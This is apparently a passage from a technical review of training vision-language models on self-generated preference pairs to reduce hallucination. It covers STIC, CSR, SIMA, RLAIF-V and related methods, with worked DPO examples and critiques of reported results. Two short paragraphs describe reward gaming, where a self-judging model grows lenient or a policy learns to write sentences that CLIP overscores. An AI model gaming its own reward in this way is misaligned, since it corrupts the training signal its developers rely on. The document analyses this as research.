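POVID did much less well in a later test. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, ran the released model on AMBER and found hallucinations in 34.3% of its descriptions, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5 without POVID. On Object HalBench, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 55.7% to 50.7%. These benchmarks differ from the one in the original paper, but a method that halves CHAIR-S should have had a larger effect on them.

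### Changing the prompt

*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces STIC, a method that varies the prompt as well as the image. It starts with 6,000 COCO photographs without captions. For each photograph, the model writes the chosen description in response to a long prompt that asks in turn about the subjects, setting, mood, colours and details. For the rejected description, the model gets, with equal probability, either a misleading prompt, such as one asking for objects that could plausibly be in the scene, or an ordinary prompt with a copy of the photograph in distorted colours or low resolution.

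The loss is DPO with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)\big],\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{1}{1024}$$

The term rewards the model for making the chosen description more probable in absolute terms, which plain DPO does not guarantee.

In a second stage, STIC reuses 5,000 examples from the model's instruction data. The model first describes each image, and STIC inserts the description before the original question. It then fine-tunes the model to give the original answer, so that the model learns to use its own descriptions. At test time, the model can also describe an image before answering a question.

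The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 improved from 54.7 to 58.7 on average over seven benchmarks, and the older LLaVA-1.5 from 45.3 to 47.0. About 1.1 points of LLaVA-1.6's gain came from describing the image first at test time. Before this training, describing the image first lowered the model's average by 2.3 points, so the training made the descriptions more useful. The rejected answers also helped. When Deng, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on only the chosen descriptions in the first stage, the score on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, rose from 68.9 to 71.8 instead of 75.3, and the LLaVA-Bench score fell slightly below its starting point.

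STIC had outside help with its prompts. GPT-4 drafted them, and the researchers selected and tested the good ones. In a side experiment without training, they had LLaVA-1.6 describe each image before answering. LLaVA-1.6 scored 42.9 on MM-Vet with GPT-4's detailed prompt and 40.0 with a prompt from Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model.

| | SeVa | POVID | STIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | The model's answer to the original image | An answer from LLaVA's instruction data | The model's description from a detailed prompt |
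| Rejected answer | The model's answer to an altered image | The chosen answer with GPT-4V's errors, and the model's predictions from a noisy image | The model's description from a misleading prompt or a degraded image |
| Data | About 8,000 pairs | 17,000 examples | 6,000 pairs and 5,000 instruction examples |
| Outside help | Questions from instruction data | GPT-4V's errors and GPT-4's original answers | GPT-4's prompts and, in the second stage, instruction answers |
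| MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30.5 to 37.2 | 30.5 to 31.8 | 31.1 to 32.6 |

### One pair in full

A photograph in the STIC paper shows a skier in mid-air. Given a detailed prompt, the model describes a blue and yellow jacket and a black helmet. A program then shifts the photograph's colours. Given this altered copy and the short prompt "Explain what is depicted in the photograph", the model describes a purple jacket, blue trousers and a purple sky. The finished training example contains only the original photograph, the short prompt and the two descriptions.

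To see what DPO does with the pair, shorten the descriptions to "The skier wears a blue and yellow jacket" and "The skier wears a purple jacket". The first four words are the same in both, so they cancel in the loss. Suppose the reference model, looking at the original photograph, gives "blue" a probability of 50% as the next word and "purple" 5%. After a few updates the policy gives them 60% and 3%, and the probabilities of the later words have not changed. The log-ratios are then

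$$\rho_\theta(y_w)=\log\frac{0.60}{0.50}\approx 0.18,\qquad \rho_\theta(y_l)=\log\frac{0.03}{0.05}\approx -0.51$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.069 and the loss is 0.659, down from 0.693 at the start.

The policy has become less likely to call this jacket purple, which was already unlikely. The training is useful if the effect generalizes to other images where the colour the model would guess conflicts with the colour shown. But the example leaves out the altered copy, for which "purple" would have been right, so the model could lower the loss just as well by avoiding the word.

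The full descriptions also differ in more than colour. The chosen one answers a prompt that asks about mood and composition, so DPO teaches the model to describe these when the prompt is short. This may be welcome, but it does not make the descriptions more accurate.

### When the rejected answer is just as good

STIC also produced a rejected description of the same skier from a low-resolution copy of the image. The description gets the blue and yellow clothing right, and its main fault is leaving open whether the person is skiing or snowboarding. In another pair, the low-resolution copy of a birthday photograph led to a short description of a child looking at a cake with candles. That description is vague but apparently true, and DPO still makes descriptions like these less probable.

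Deng and colleagues write in their survey that the drawback of altering inputs is that a slightly distorted image sometimes leads to a better answer than the original does. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time from original images and 50% from altered ones, and the two outcomes are independent. Labeling the original image's answer as better is then right in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs and backwards in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the other half, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the label carries no information about accuracy.

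The labels are least reliable on the hardest questions, where the model most needs to improve. If the original yields a correct answer 30% of the time and the copy 25%, and the two outcomes are independent, the label is right in 22.5% of pairs and backwards in 17.5%. Backwards labels should be less common than this in practice, because noise rarely turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

Three methods from 2026 try to deal with this. *Trident* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that an automatically generated chosen answer may be no better than the rejected one. It replaces the pair with a triplet: an enriched answer as the chosen one, a degraded answer as the rejected one, and a neutral answer as an anchor between them. The model produces all three, using altered images and summaries of its own text. The loss then requires clear separation between the three, by a margin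 that adapts to the triplet, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

After one pass of training on 4,000 triplets, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 11.3% of its AMBER descriptions, about a third of the 34.7% that Yang and colleagues measured before this training. Its precision on POPE was 95.70%, so nearly all of its "yes" answers were correct. Precision can overstate a model's accuracy, because a model can raise it by answering "yes" only in the clearest cases.

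In *Trident*, the order of the answers still depends on how they were produced. AVES-DPO, introduced in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), checks the answers themselves. It uses consensus to detect hallucinations, then guides the model to correct its own answer, so the two answers in a pair differ where the check found a problem. Lim and colleagues report fewer hallucinations than earlier methods with 5,200 samples. The consensus check reintroduces a form of judging, as in CSR, where the model scores its own answers. Consensus works well for exposing random errors, but if a model tends to report a fork beside every plate, its answers will agree on the fork even when it isn't in the image.

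In *SMPRO*, Swetha, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept that single labels are unreliable and rank groups of answers instead. The model answers a question several times each for the original image, a noisy copy and a noisier copy. To keep the answers varied, they prompt the model for its reasoning and use a high sampling temperature (which makes less probable words more common). They assume that answers about the original image are better than those about the noisy copy, which are better than those about the noisier copy, and they do not rank answers within a group. Three groups of three answers give 27 comparisons across groups, instead of the one comparison from a single pair.

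To train on such a ranking, SMPRO computes the log-ratio of every answer and sorts them. Ordinary sorting swaps two numbers or leaves them alone, so a small change in the model usually has no effect on the order, and training gets no signal from it. SMPRO uses a soft swap. For two log-ratios $a$ and $b$, the smaller one becomes

$$\mathrm{softmin}(a,b)=a\,f(b-a)+b\,f(a-b),\qquad f(z)=\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\kappa z)+\tfrac12$$

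where $\kappa$ sets how sharp the swap is and $\pi$ is here the number. For $a=0.5$, $b=-0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, the soft minimum is −0.25, a blend of the two values. A series of these swaps gives each answer a probability of ending up at each rank. The loss adds up the probabilities by group and penalizes a group whose answers land in the wrong part of the order. An odd answer in the wrong group therefore does less damage than a backwards pair would.

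SMPRO reached 82.4% on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and 81.9% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. On the reasoning half of MME, it scored 34 points above its base model and 27.4 points above SeVa. Part of the gain probably comes from having more answers for each image, regardless of how they are ranked.

### Answers the model would never write

If the rejected answer is no worse than the chosen one, the label is wrong. Even with a correct label, DPO may learn little if the chosen answer is very unlike anything the model would write. This is because the penalty for moving away from the reference model averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The ratio becomes enormous when the policy gives a noticeable probability to an answer that the reference model almost never produces. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO cannot learn an answer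 that the reference model would never produce. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability. The usual definition is stricter and requires the current policy to have generated the answer.

DPO never computes this penalty directly, but the same obstacle appears in its loss. Suppose GPT-4V writes a chosen answer to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a trillion, and training makes it a million times more probable. Its log-ratio is now 13.8. If the rejected answer's probability has not changed and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is 1.38, and the pair's weight in further training has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, as if the pair were largely learned. But the chosen answer's probability is still only one in a million, so the model will almost never write it.

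Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly in *P2-DPO* that the training signal vanishes because the reference probability is close to zero. That can't be right at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical then, so the ratio of their probabilities is one however small both are. The signal fades only as the policy moves away from the reference model during training.

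The probability of a whole answer is also an awkward measure. An ordinary 100-token answer, with a probability of 70% for each token, has a total probability of about $3\times10^{-16}$. Yang and colleagues therefore used the average log-probability per token for their measurements.

They tested the idea with a method called OPA-DPO. GPT-4V corrects the model's answers with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these corrections and on the preferred answers from an existing dataset, which makes both kinds of answer probable, and use the result as the starting point and reference model for DPO. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples with and without the fine-tuning step. The figures are shares of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination:

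| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that adding the fine-tuning step to DPO roughly halves the rate. For the smaller model, however, each step alone lowers it by about 12 points and both together by 23, as one would expect if the steps worked independently. The larger model is better evidence that fine-tuning helps DPO. Fine-tuning alone lowers its rate by 10.4 points and DPO alone by 4.3, but together they lower it by 19.0, so DPO does seem to work better once the corrected answers are probable.

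Measurements of the models agree with these results. On 200 heavily corrected answers, DPO alone hardly changed the probability of the corrections. The smaller model's average divergence from its starting point was 0.039 per token after DPO alone and 0.371 after both fine-tuning and DPO, although fine-tuning accounts for most of the difference.

Despite this improvement, the smaller model mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images (47.9%, down from 51.6%), and its accuracy on POPE's hardest questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues say the trained models avoid uncertain statements, which removes some true details along with the false ones.

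If the argument for on-policy data holds, self-generated pairs have an advantage besides their price. SeVa's chosen answers come from the model, given the same image and question, so they are on-policy by any definition. STIC's are slightly less so, because the model wrote them for a different prompt. The source of the rejected answers also matters, since Yang and colleagues blame POVID's weak results in their test on rejected answers whose errors did not come from the model. RLAIF-V, which samples both answers from the same prompt and image and has another model check them for errors, did much better in the same test, with hallucinations in 16.2% of descriptions. But on-policy data can still depend on an outside model, as OPA-DPO's does on GPT-4V.

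### Rejected answers that are too easy

DPO can separate some of STIC's rejected descriptions from the chosen ones by their wording alone. In one rejected description, a reply to a misleading prompt about a dinner party, the model wrote that "you might imagine" several objects and activities just out of frame.

Easy rejected answers can also do harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an answer, most of that probability shifts to whatever was already most likely under the model.

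Suppose a model choosing one word for a jacket's color gives "blue" a probability of 70%, "navy" 25% and "purple" 5%, and the rejected word is "banana", with a probability near zero. The model computes a raw score for each word, then converts the scores into probabilities. A training step that pushes "banana" down lowers its score and raises every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. With a step size of one, "blue" rises to 79%, while "navy" falls to 18% and "purple" to 3%. Because "banana" already had almost no chance of appearing, the step only makes the model more confident in "blue", whether or not the jacket is blue.

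DPO limits the damage to some extent, because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue that this is too slow for moderately easy answers, whose probability is already low while their pairs still carry weight. Their method, CW-DPO, adds a factor that depends on how plausible the rejected answer still is to the model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-c\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big),\qquad c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_0}{\tau}\right)$$

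Here $\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, $\ell_0$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how gradually the answer's influence changes around that threshold. For illustration, if $\ell_0=-3$ and $\tau=0.5$, a rejected answer that averages −1 keeps 98% of its influence, while one that averages −5 keeps 2%. An answer that was hard at first loses influence as training makes the model less likely to produce it.

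Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, a much larger model than those in the 2024 papers. Plain DPO raised its MMMU accuracy from 70.2% to 71.1% and left its MMBench accuracy at 84.9%. CW-DPO reached 74.6% and 89.6%. Replacing the new factor with a constant lowered these scores only to 73.6% and 88.3%, so the factor explains only part of the gain. CW-DPO also has a gentler fine-tuning stage before DPO.

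The effect on confidence is more direct evidence of squeezing. In a separate test on captions, plain DPO often gave the most likely word a probability above 80%, compared with 50 to 60% for CW-DPO. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with plain DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with CW-DPO.

These pairs were not self-generated, however. GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by making small changes to good ones, so the labels were fairly reliable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or self-generated preferences would need further safeguards.

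In self-generated pairs, making the rejected answer harder to tell from the chosen one also makes the label less reliable. Heavy noise makes the rejected answer reliably worse but often absurd, while light noise keeps it plausible but sometimes leaves it as good as the chosen one. In SeVa's tests, the MM-Vet score was 33.7 with image flipping, 37.2 with moderate noise and 34.6 with strong noise. To address this trade-off, *P2-DPO* keeps a pair only if both answers are fluent and the difference between their log-probabilities falls within a set range, which removes the most lopsided pairs. However, because this filter relies on the model's own probabilities, a false answer can still pass as the chosen one if the model assigns it a high probability.

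## Letting the model score its own answers

SeVa and STIC choose the preferred answer in each pair before generating either one, so they mislabel the pair when the altered image produces the better answer. Finding these errors requires comparing the two answers, and the cheapest way to do that is to use the model that wrote them.

### Naming the better of two answers

Yuan and colleagues proposed this approach for text-only models in 2024 and called it self-rewarding. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Fan and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 as a baseline for their own method. They sampled two answers to each question about an image, then showed the model both and told it to reply with only "response 1" or "response 2". They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, using the answer it picked as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one.

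This procedure roughly halved how often the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image. On 500 COCO photographs, the percentage of descriptions with this error, called CHAIR-S, fell from 48.8 to 24.0. However, the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, worsened from 63.4 to 61.2. The 13-billion-parameter model also made fewer of these errors but scored worse on open-ended answers, with CHAIR-S falling from 48.3 to 37.0 and LLaVA-Bench from 70.7 to 65.6.

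One published description suggests how both can happen. For a photograph of a city bus, the self-rewarded model wrote about "the bustling atmosphere of a busy urban environment" and the role of public transport in people's lives. CHAIR counts only objects, so such remarks don't worsen the score, but they add little to the description's quality. This is only one example, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how long or detailed the self-rewarded answers generally were.

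### A judge with the writer's blind spots

When the model judges its own answers, it may misread an image the same way it did when writing them, and so prefer a false answer. Training on that preference with DPO makes the repeated error more likely, although errors that vary between samples may average out over thousands of pairs.

A vision-language model that grades itself can also go wrong in a way a text-only model can't, by hardly using the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* by removing the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, LLaVA-1.5-13B picked the same answer as people 56.2% of the time with the image and 53.3% without it, where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-4o matched people more often, but removing the image lowered its accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

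Instead, the judges mostly favored the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more to a minimal reply. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, then split the benchmark by whether people had preferred that answer. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, far worse than guessing, when they had preferred the less informative one. Length explains only part of this gap, which was still 44.6 percentage points between answers of similar length.

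The judges often had the knowledge they needed. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer declines to give a name, and the other invents one and claims it is inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, one model correctly replied that the name wasn't visible, but as a judge it still picked the answer with the invented name. So a model can be worse at judging answers than its skill at answering questions suggests.

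This looks discouraging for self-rewarding, yet plain self-rewarding halved CHAIR-S. If a judge is right 56% of the time, about 56 of every 100 pairs push the model the right way and 44 the wrong way. That surplus of 12 could be enough to learn from if the errors were random, but a bias towards informative answers should favour those that claim more, and so increase hallucination. The bias may have less effect in self-rewarding because two samples from one model are closer in informativeness than answers from different models. Nobody seems to have tested this on LLaVA's own pairs.

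Training can also change the judge when the judge shares parameters with the policy, a problem that *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) highlights in models that generate images. Each policy update then changes the scores as well. If the judge becomes more lenient, the scores rise just as they would if the answers had improved, and no signal inside the training loop distinguishes the two cases.

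### How CSR builds a pair

Zhou and colleagues' Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) replaces the model's written verdict with two numbers, the probability the model assigns to a sentence and a measure of how well the sentence matches the image.

CSR writes and scores its answers one sentence at a time. The model generates several candidates for the first sentence, each ending at a full stop. CSR scores them all, keeps the $k$ best and the $k$ worst, and has the model continue each of these with several candidates for the next sentence, repeating the process until the answers are complete. It keeps the worst candidates, which ordinary beam search would discard, because it needs bad answers for the rejected side of each pair. The search is five candidates wide, with a penalty for candidates that are too similar.

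The likelihood score of a sentence $s$ with $N$ tokens is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence:

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(s_t\mid I,x,s_{<t})$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Zhou and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the sentence follows the instruction. It measures the model's confidence, so it has all the blind spots described above.

The second score comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors. CLIP's training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. The score is

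$$R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(F_I(I),F_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

where $F_I(I)$ is the vector for the image and $F_T(s)$ the one for the sentence. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP can read only short texts, so the search limits each new sentence to 74 tokens.

A sentence's reward is the weighted sum of the two scores, and an answer's reward is the sum over its sentences:

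$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s),\qquad R(y)=\sum_{s\in y}R(s),\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected answer. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. In the next round, the updated model generates new pairs and serves as the reference model.

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on the same set of about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, without using the answers that came with them. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours on one GPU for the smaller model and five for the larger.

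The CSR paper also compares the model's rejected answers with ones GPT-4 wrote by adding errors to the chosen answers. In 500 examples, the model gave GPT-4's versions lower probabilities than its own rejected answers, so GPT-4's were easier to tell apart from good answers. This is consistent with the previous section's argument for on-policy data, but it doesn't show whether CSR's labels were right.

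### What the training achieved

| | 7B: before | Plain self-rewarding | CSR | 13B: before | Plain self-rewarding | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S (lower is better) | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| CHAIR-I (lower is better) | 14.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 31.4 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
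| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

On the smaller model, CSR lowered CHAIR-S by 27.8 points, and plain self-rewarding lowered it by 24.8. The three-point difference amounts to 15 of the 500 captions, which could easily be chance. The larger model's results are better evidence that CSR reduces hallucination more than plain self-rewarding does, because the difference there is nine points, or 45 captions.

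CSR's clearest advantage is on LLaVA-Bench, where it raised both models' scores while plain self-rewarding lowered them. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, but the gap is at least about nine points for both models. CSR scores answers differently from plain self-rewarding, but it also picks the best and worst of many candidates instead of comparing two samples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

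Shorter answers alone don't explain the lower CHAIR scores. The smaller model's answers became about 6% shorter, but the larger model's became 20% longer and still contained far fewer invented objects.

Zhou and colleagues tracked progress over the rounds by averaging twelve scores, converted to a common scale where higher is better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average started at 66.61 and rose by 4.41 points in the first round, 0.72 in the second and 0.35 in the third, reaching 72.09. Two more rounds added 0.15 each. Over half of the gain from the first three rounds comes from the two CHAIR scores, so the average partly repeats the hallucination result.

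CSR also improved Vila, another 7-billion-parameter model. Vila's MM-Vet score rose from 34.9 to 39.8, but its CHAIR-S score, which measures object hallucination, fell only from 31.0 to 28.0. Vila hallucinated objects far less often than LLaVA-1.5 to begin with, which may have left less for CSR to correct.

### What the two scores contribute

Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller model with each score alone. The average rose from 66.61 to 68.46 with the likelihood score, to 67.49 with the image score, and to 72.39 with both. The gain from using both scores was about twice the sum of their separate gains. The 72.39 figure matches the average after five rounds, not three, but the three-round average of 72.09 would lead to the same conclusion. Another version of the paper has somewhat lower averages in the same order, from 65.96 before training to 70.99 with both scores.

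By the printed formula, this should be impossible. Take a sentence of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 70%, and suppose its cosine with the image is 0.25. Its likelihood score is $0.7^{15}\approx 0.005$ and its image score is 25, so its reward is

$$0.9\times 25+0.1\times 0.005=22.5005$$

A second sentence might have a cosine of 0.24 and 15 tokens, each with a probability of 99% under the model. Its likelihood score is 0.86, over 170 times that of the first sentence, but its reward is only $21.6+0.086\approx 21.7$. Even the highest possible likelihood, 1, would add just 0.1 to the reward, about as much as a rise of 0.001 in the cosine. Practically every comparison would therefore depend on the image score, and using both scores would give practically the same pairs as using the image score alone.

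The published results don't behave that way. Zhou and colleagues tried other values of $\lambda$, the weight on the image score. The averages for 0.1 and 0.5 below follow from their individual scores by the same calculation:

| $\lambda$ | 0 (likelihood only) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 (image match only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve scores | 68.5 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 67.5 |
| CHAIR-S | not given | 40.8 | 28.2 | 21.0 | not given |

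Even with $\lambda=0.1$, the image score of the first sentence above would add 2.5 to the reward, and its likelihood only 0.0045. Training with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 should then give nearly the same model, yet CHAIR-S ranges from 40.8 to 21.0. The reported rewards don't fit the formula either, since chosen answers average about 0.5, while a single sentence with a cosine of 0.25 should get a reward of 22.5.

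The most likely explanation is that the program rescales the scores before adding them, a step that the paper and its appendix don't describe. CSR therefore probably does take the likelihood into account. But anyone who follows the printed formula will implement a different method, in which the result depends almost entirely on CLIP's score.

If the two scores have comparable scales, the sharp drop between 0.9 and 1 makes sense. CLIP compares a sentence with the image without taking the question into account, so it can give a high score to a sentence that names visible objects but doesn't answer the question. A little weight on the likelihood would be enough to exclude many such sentences. The drop could also come from differences in how Zhou and colleagues ran the two experiments, such as the number of rounds.

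Adding up the sentence rewards also favors longer answers. No reward can be negative, so an extra sentence never lowers the total. Four sentences with an image score of 25 each total 90 after weighting, while five with 21 each total 94.5, so the longer answer scores higher even though each of its sentences fits the image less well. The likelihood score favors short sentences, since five tokens with a probability of 70% each have a joint probability of 17%, and fifteen have 0.5%. Training on these totals should make answers longer, which happened with the larger model but not the smaller one. The program may average the sentences instead, or the effect may be weak in practice.

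### What the theorem shows

Zhou and colleagues support CSR with a theorem about a much simpler setting, in which the image, the question and the answer are vectors. The correct answer is a weighted sum of image and question plus noise, and the model's answers vary randomly around a weighted sum with different weights. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a CLIP that recovers the true content of image and text, and training that makes the model produce exactly the answer with the highest reward.

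The theorem rests mainly on two further assumptions: the correct answer depends much more on the image than on the question, but the model relies much more on the question. Under its assumptions, using the image score to some extent gives better answers than ignoring it.

A version with single numbers shows why. Let $v$ stand for the image and $t$ for the question, independent of each other and equally variable. The correct answer is $v+0.1t$, but the model answers $0.1v+t$. With weight $\lambda$ on the image score, the reward of an answer $y$ is

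$$\lambda\,v\,y-(1-\lambda)\,(y-0.1v-t)^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with the image, and the second penalizes distance from what the model would have said. The highest reward goes to

$$y=0.1v+t+\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}\,v$$

which is $4.6v+t$ for $\lambda=0.9$. The model's original answer leaves 96% of the variation in the correct answer unexplained, and the new one leaves 1%. But if the correct answer had been $0.1v+t$ all along, the same reward would have taken a perfect model and left 90% unexplained. The image score helps here because the assumptions say that the model neglects the image.

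The theorem also contradicts the paper's formula. In the theorem, $\lambda=1$ means leaving out the image score, but in the printed reward it means using only the image score. This looks like a slip in notation, because the proof swaps the two weights and the argument is consistent with that change. The theorem does not explain the experiments very well either. In its scalar version, weights close to 1 do as well as 0.9, but in the experiments the image score alone gave the smallest gain.

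### How much of CSR is the model's own

CSR needs no human labels and no answers from a larger model, but it depends on CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to match images with text. Deng and colleagues therefore place it at L3 on their scale, among methods that use outside checkers. Elsewhere, though, they list it with methods in which the model produces its own rewards.

Both descriptions are partly true, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder. Zhou and colleagues chose the matching CLIP model for scoring, so only its text encoder is new. If the image encoder loses a small detail, such as the time on a distant clock, neither LLaVA nor CLIP can recover it. CLIP is more useful against errors that start in the language model, such as adding a fork because the sentence already mentions a knife. Even then, CLIP gives one score to a whole sentence, and a single wrong word may barely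 change it. RLAIF-V avoids this by checking the claims in an answer separately.

The likelihood score changes with the policy in each round, which exposes it to the problem that *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* describes. CLIP stays fixed, so training can't make its scoring more lenient, but the policy can still learn to write sentences that CLIP scores too highly.

More recent research hasn't settled how to make a self-rewarding model use the image. *Vision-SR1*, presented at ICLR 2026, still addresses the problem of models that "skip the visual part" and answer from patterns in text. It attributes the problem to training that checks only the final answer and does not guide the visual reasoning before it.

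### Criticism by stated criteria

Another way to improve a self-judge is to tell it what to look for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with SIMA, the method introduced in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*. LLaVA-1.5 answers each of 17,000 prompts twice, once by always taking the most probable next token and once by random sampling. It then compares how accurately the two answers describe objects, the relations between them and their attributes. It writes a short reason before naming the better answer, following the format of two worked examples. To finish the round, the model is trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

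Wang and colleagues write that SIMA needs no external models or data, but the judging prompt includes a reference answer. The model has to choose the answer that agrees better with this reference, and the three criteria refer to it too. Mentioning an object counts against an answer if the reference omits it, even if the object is in the picture. The model could make most of these comparisons without the image.

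Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the model had already trained on the same reference answers during instruction tuning. SIMA therefore uses no new data, but the answers still came from outside the model, since GPT-4 wrote them for LLaVA.

| | Plain self-rewarding | CSR | SIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Two random samples | Best and worst from a search by sentence | One most-probable-token answer and one random sample |
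| Basis for the label | The model's verdict | Likelihood and image match | The model's verdict by three criteria |
| Outside help in judging | None | CLIP | Reference answers from GPT-4 |

SIMA lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S score from 50.8 to 40.9 and raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 66.1. CSR improved both scores more, but its CHAIR test used different images and prompts. With the reference answer but without SIMA's three criteria, CHAIR-S was almost as low, at 41.5, but LLaVA-Bench did not improve, at 63.3. On MMHal-Bench, the score rose from 2.04 to 2.30 with the criteria and to 2.12 without them.

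To check the labels, Wang and colleagues judged 500 pairs themselves. The model agreed with their choices on 78.2% of the pairs without the criteria and on 89.8% with the criteria, while GPT-4V agreed on 95.6%. They picked the second answer 63.4% of the time. In the one pair printed in full, the second answer is the one made of the most probable tokens. If every pair was in that order, always choosing the answer made of the most probable tokens would have matched their choices 63.4% of the time, which is the baseline for these agreement rates.

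The printed pair also shows that the model can reach a good verdict for bad reasons. The photograph is of a fruit market, and the randomly sampled answer mentions a mobile phone that the reference doesn't. Without the criteria, the model noted the phone but still chose that answer, whereas with them it chose the other one. But both times it also objected to a backpack as absent from the reference, even though the reference describes a man wearing one. It then praised the winning answer for mentioning oranges, which the reference leaves out.

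The reference answer seems more useful as a guide for the judge than as an answer to imitate. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with the reference as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This lowered CHAIR-S only to 47.3, while SIMA lowered it to 40.9. As with OPA-DPO, the model may have learned little from chosen answers it was unlikely to write.

Having the model write the reference would be cheaper still. Zou and colleagues had judges answer the question first and then compare the candidates with that answer. LLaVA-1.5-13B's agreement with people fell from 56.2% to 53.3%, partly because judges rejected true details that their answer had left out. Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidates against the image and merge them into one reference, so that the judge can check every detail in either candidate against it. This raised agreement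 to 59.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 75.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the stronger model, gained about three times as much, probably because it could find more of the candidates' errors.

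## Checking answers one claim at a time

BIRCH gave judges a merged reference against which to check each detail. Without one, a judge has to find the errors itself, even if only one of ten statements in a long description is false. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find such errors, using yes/no questions that each contained one false detail, so the correct answer was always "no". InternVL-3.5-14B answered correctly about 80% of the time when a question mentioned a single object, but its accuracy fell to about 20% as the questions included more true details alongside the false one.

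RLAIF-V, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *RLAIF-V* (2024), gets around this by never asking the judge about a whole answer.

### From several answers to one pair

The model in training answers the same question about the same image several times, with only the random seed changed. Answers sampled this way tend to be similar in style, so DPO learns mostly from differences in their content. SeVa and STIC instead alter the image or the prompt for one of the answers, which can also change its length or tone.

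A text-only language model then splits each answer into claims, short factual statements that make sense on their own. It turns each claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for this on examples from the 70-billion-parameter version.

The judge, which they call the labeller, sees the image and one question at a time. RLAIF-V reads off the probabilities that the labeller gives to "yes" and "no" as its reply, and rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. The score of an answer $y$ with $m$ claims is minus the number of rejected claims:

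$$S(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big]$$

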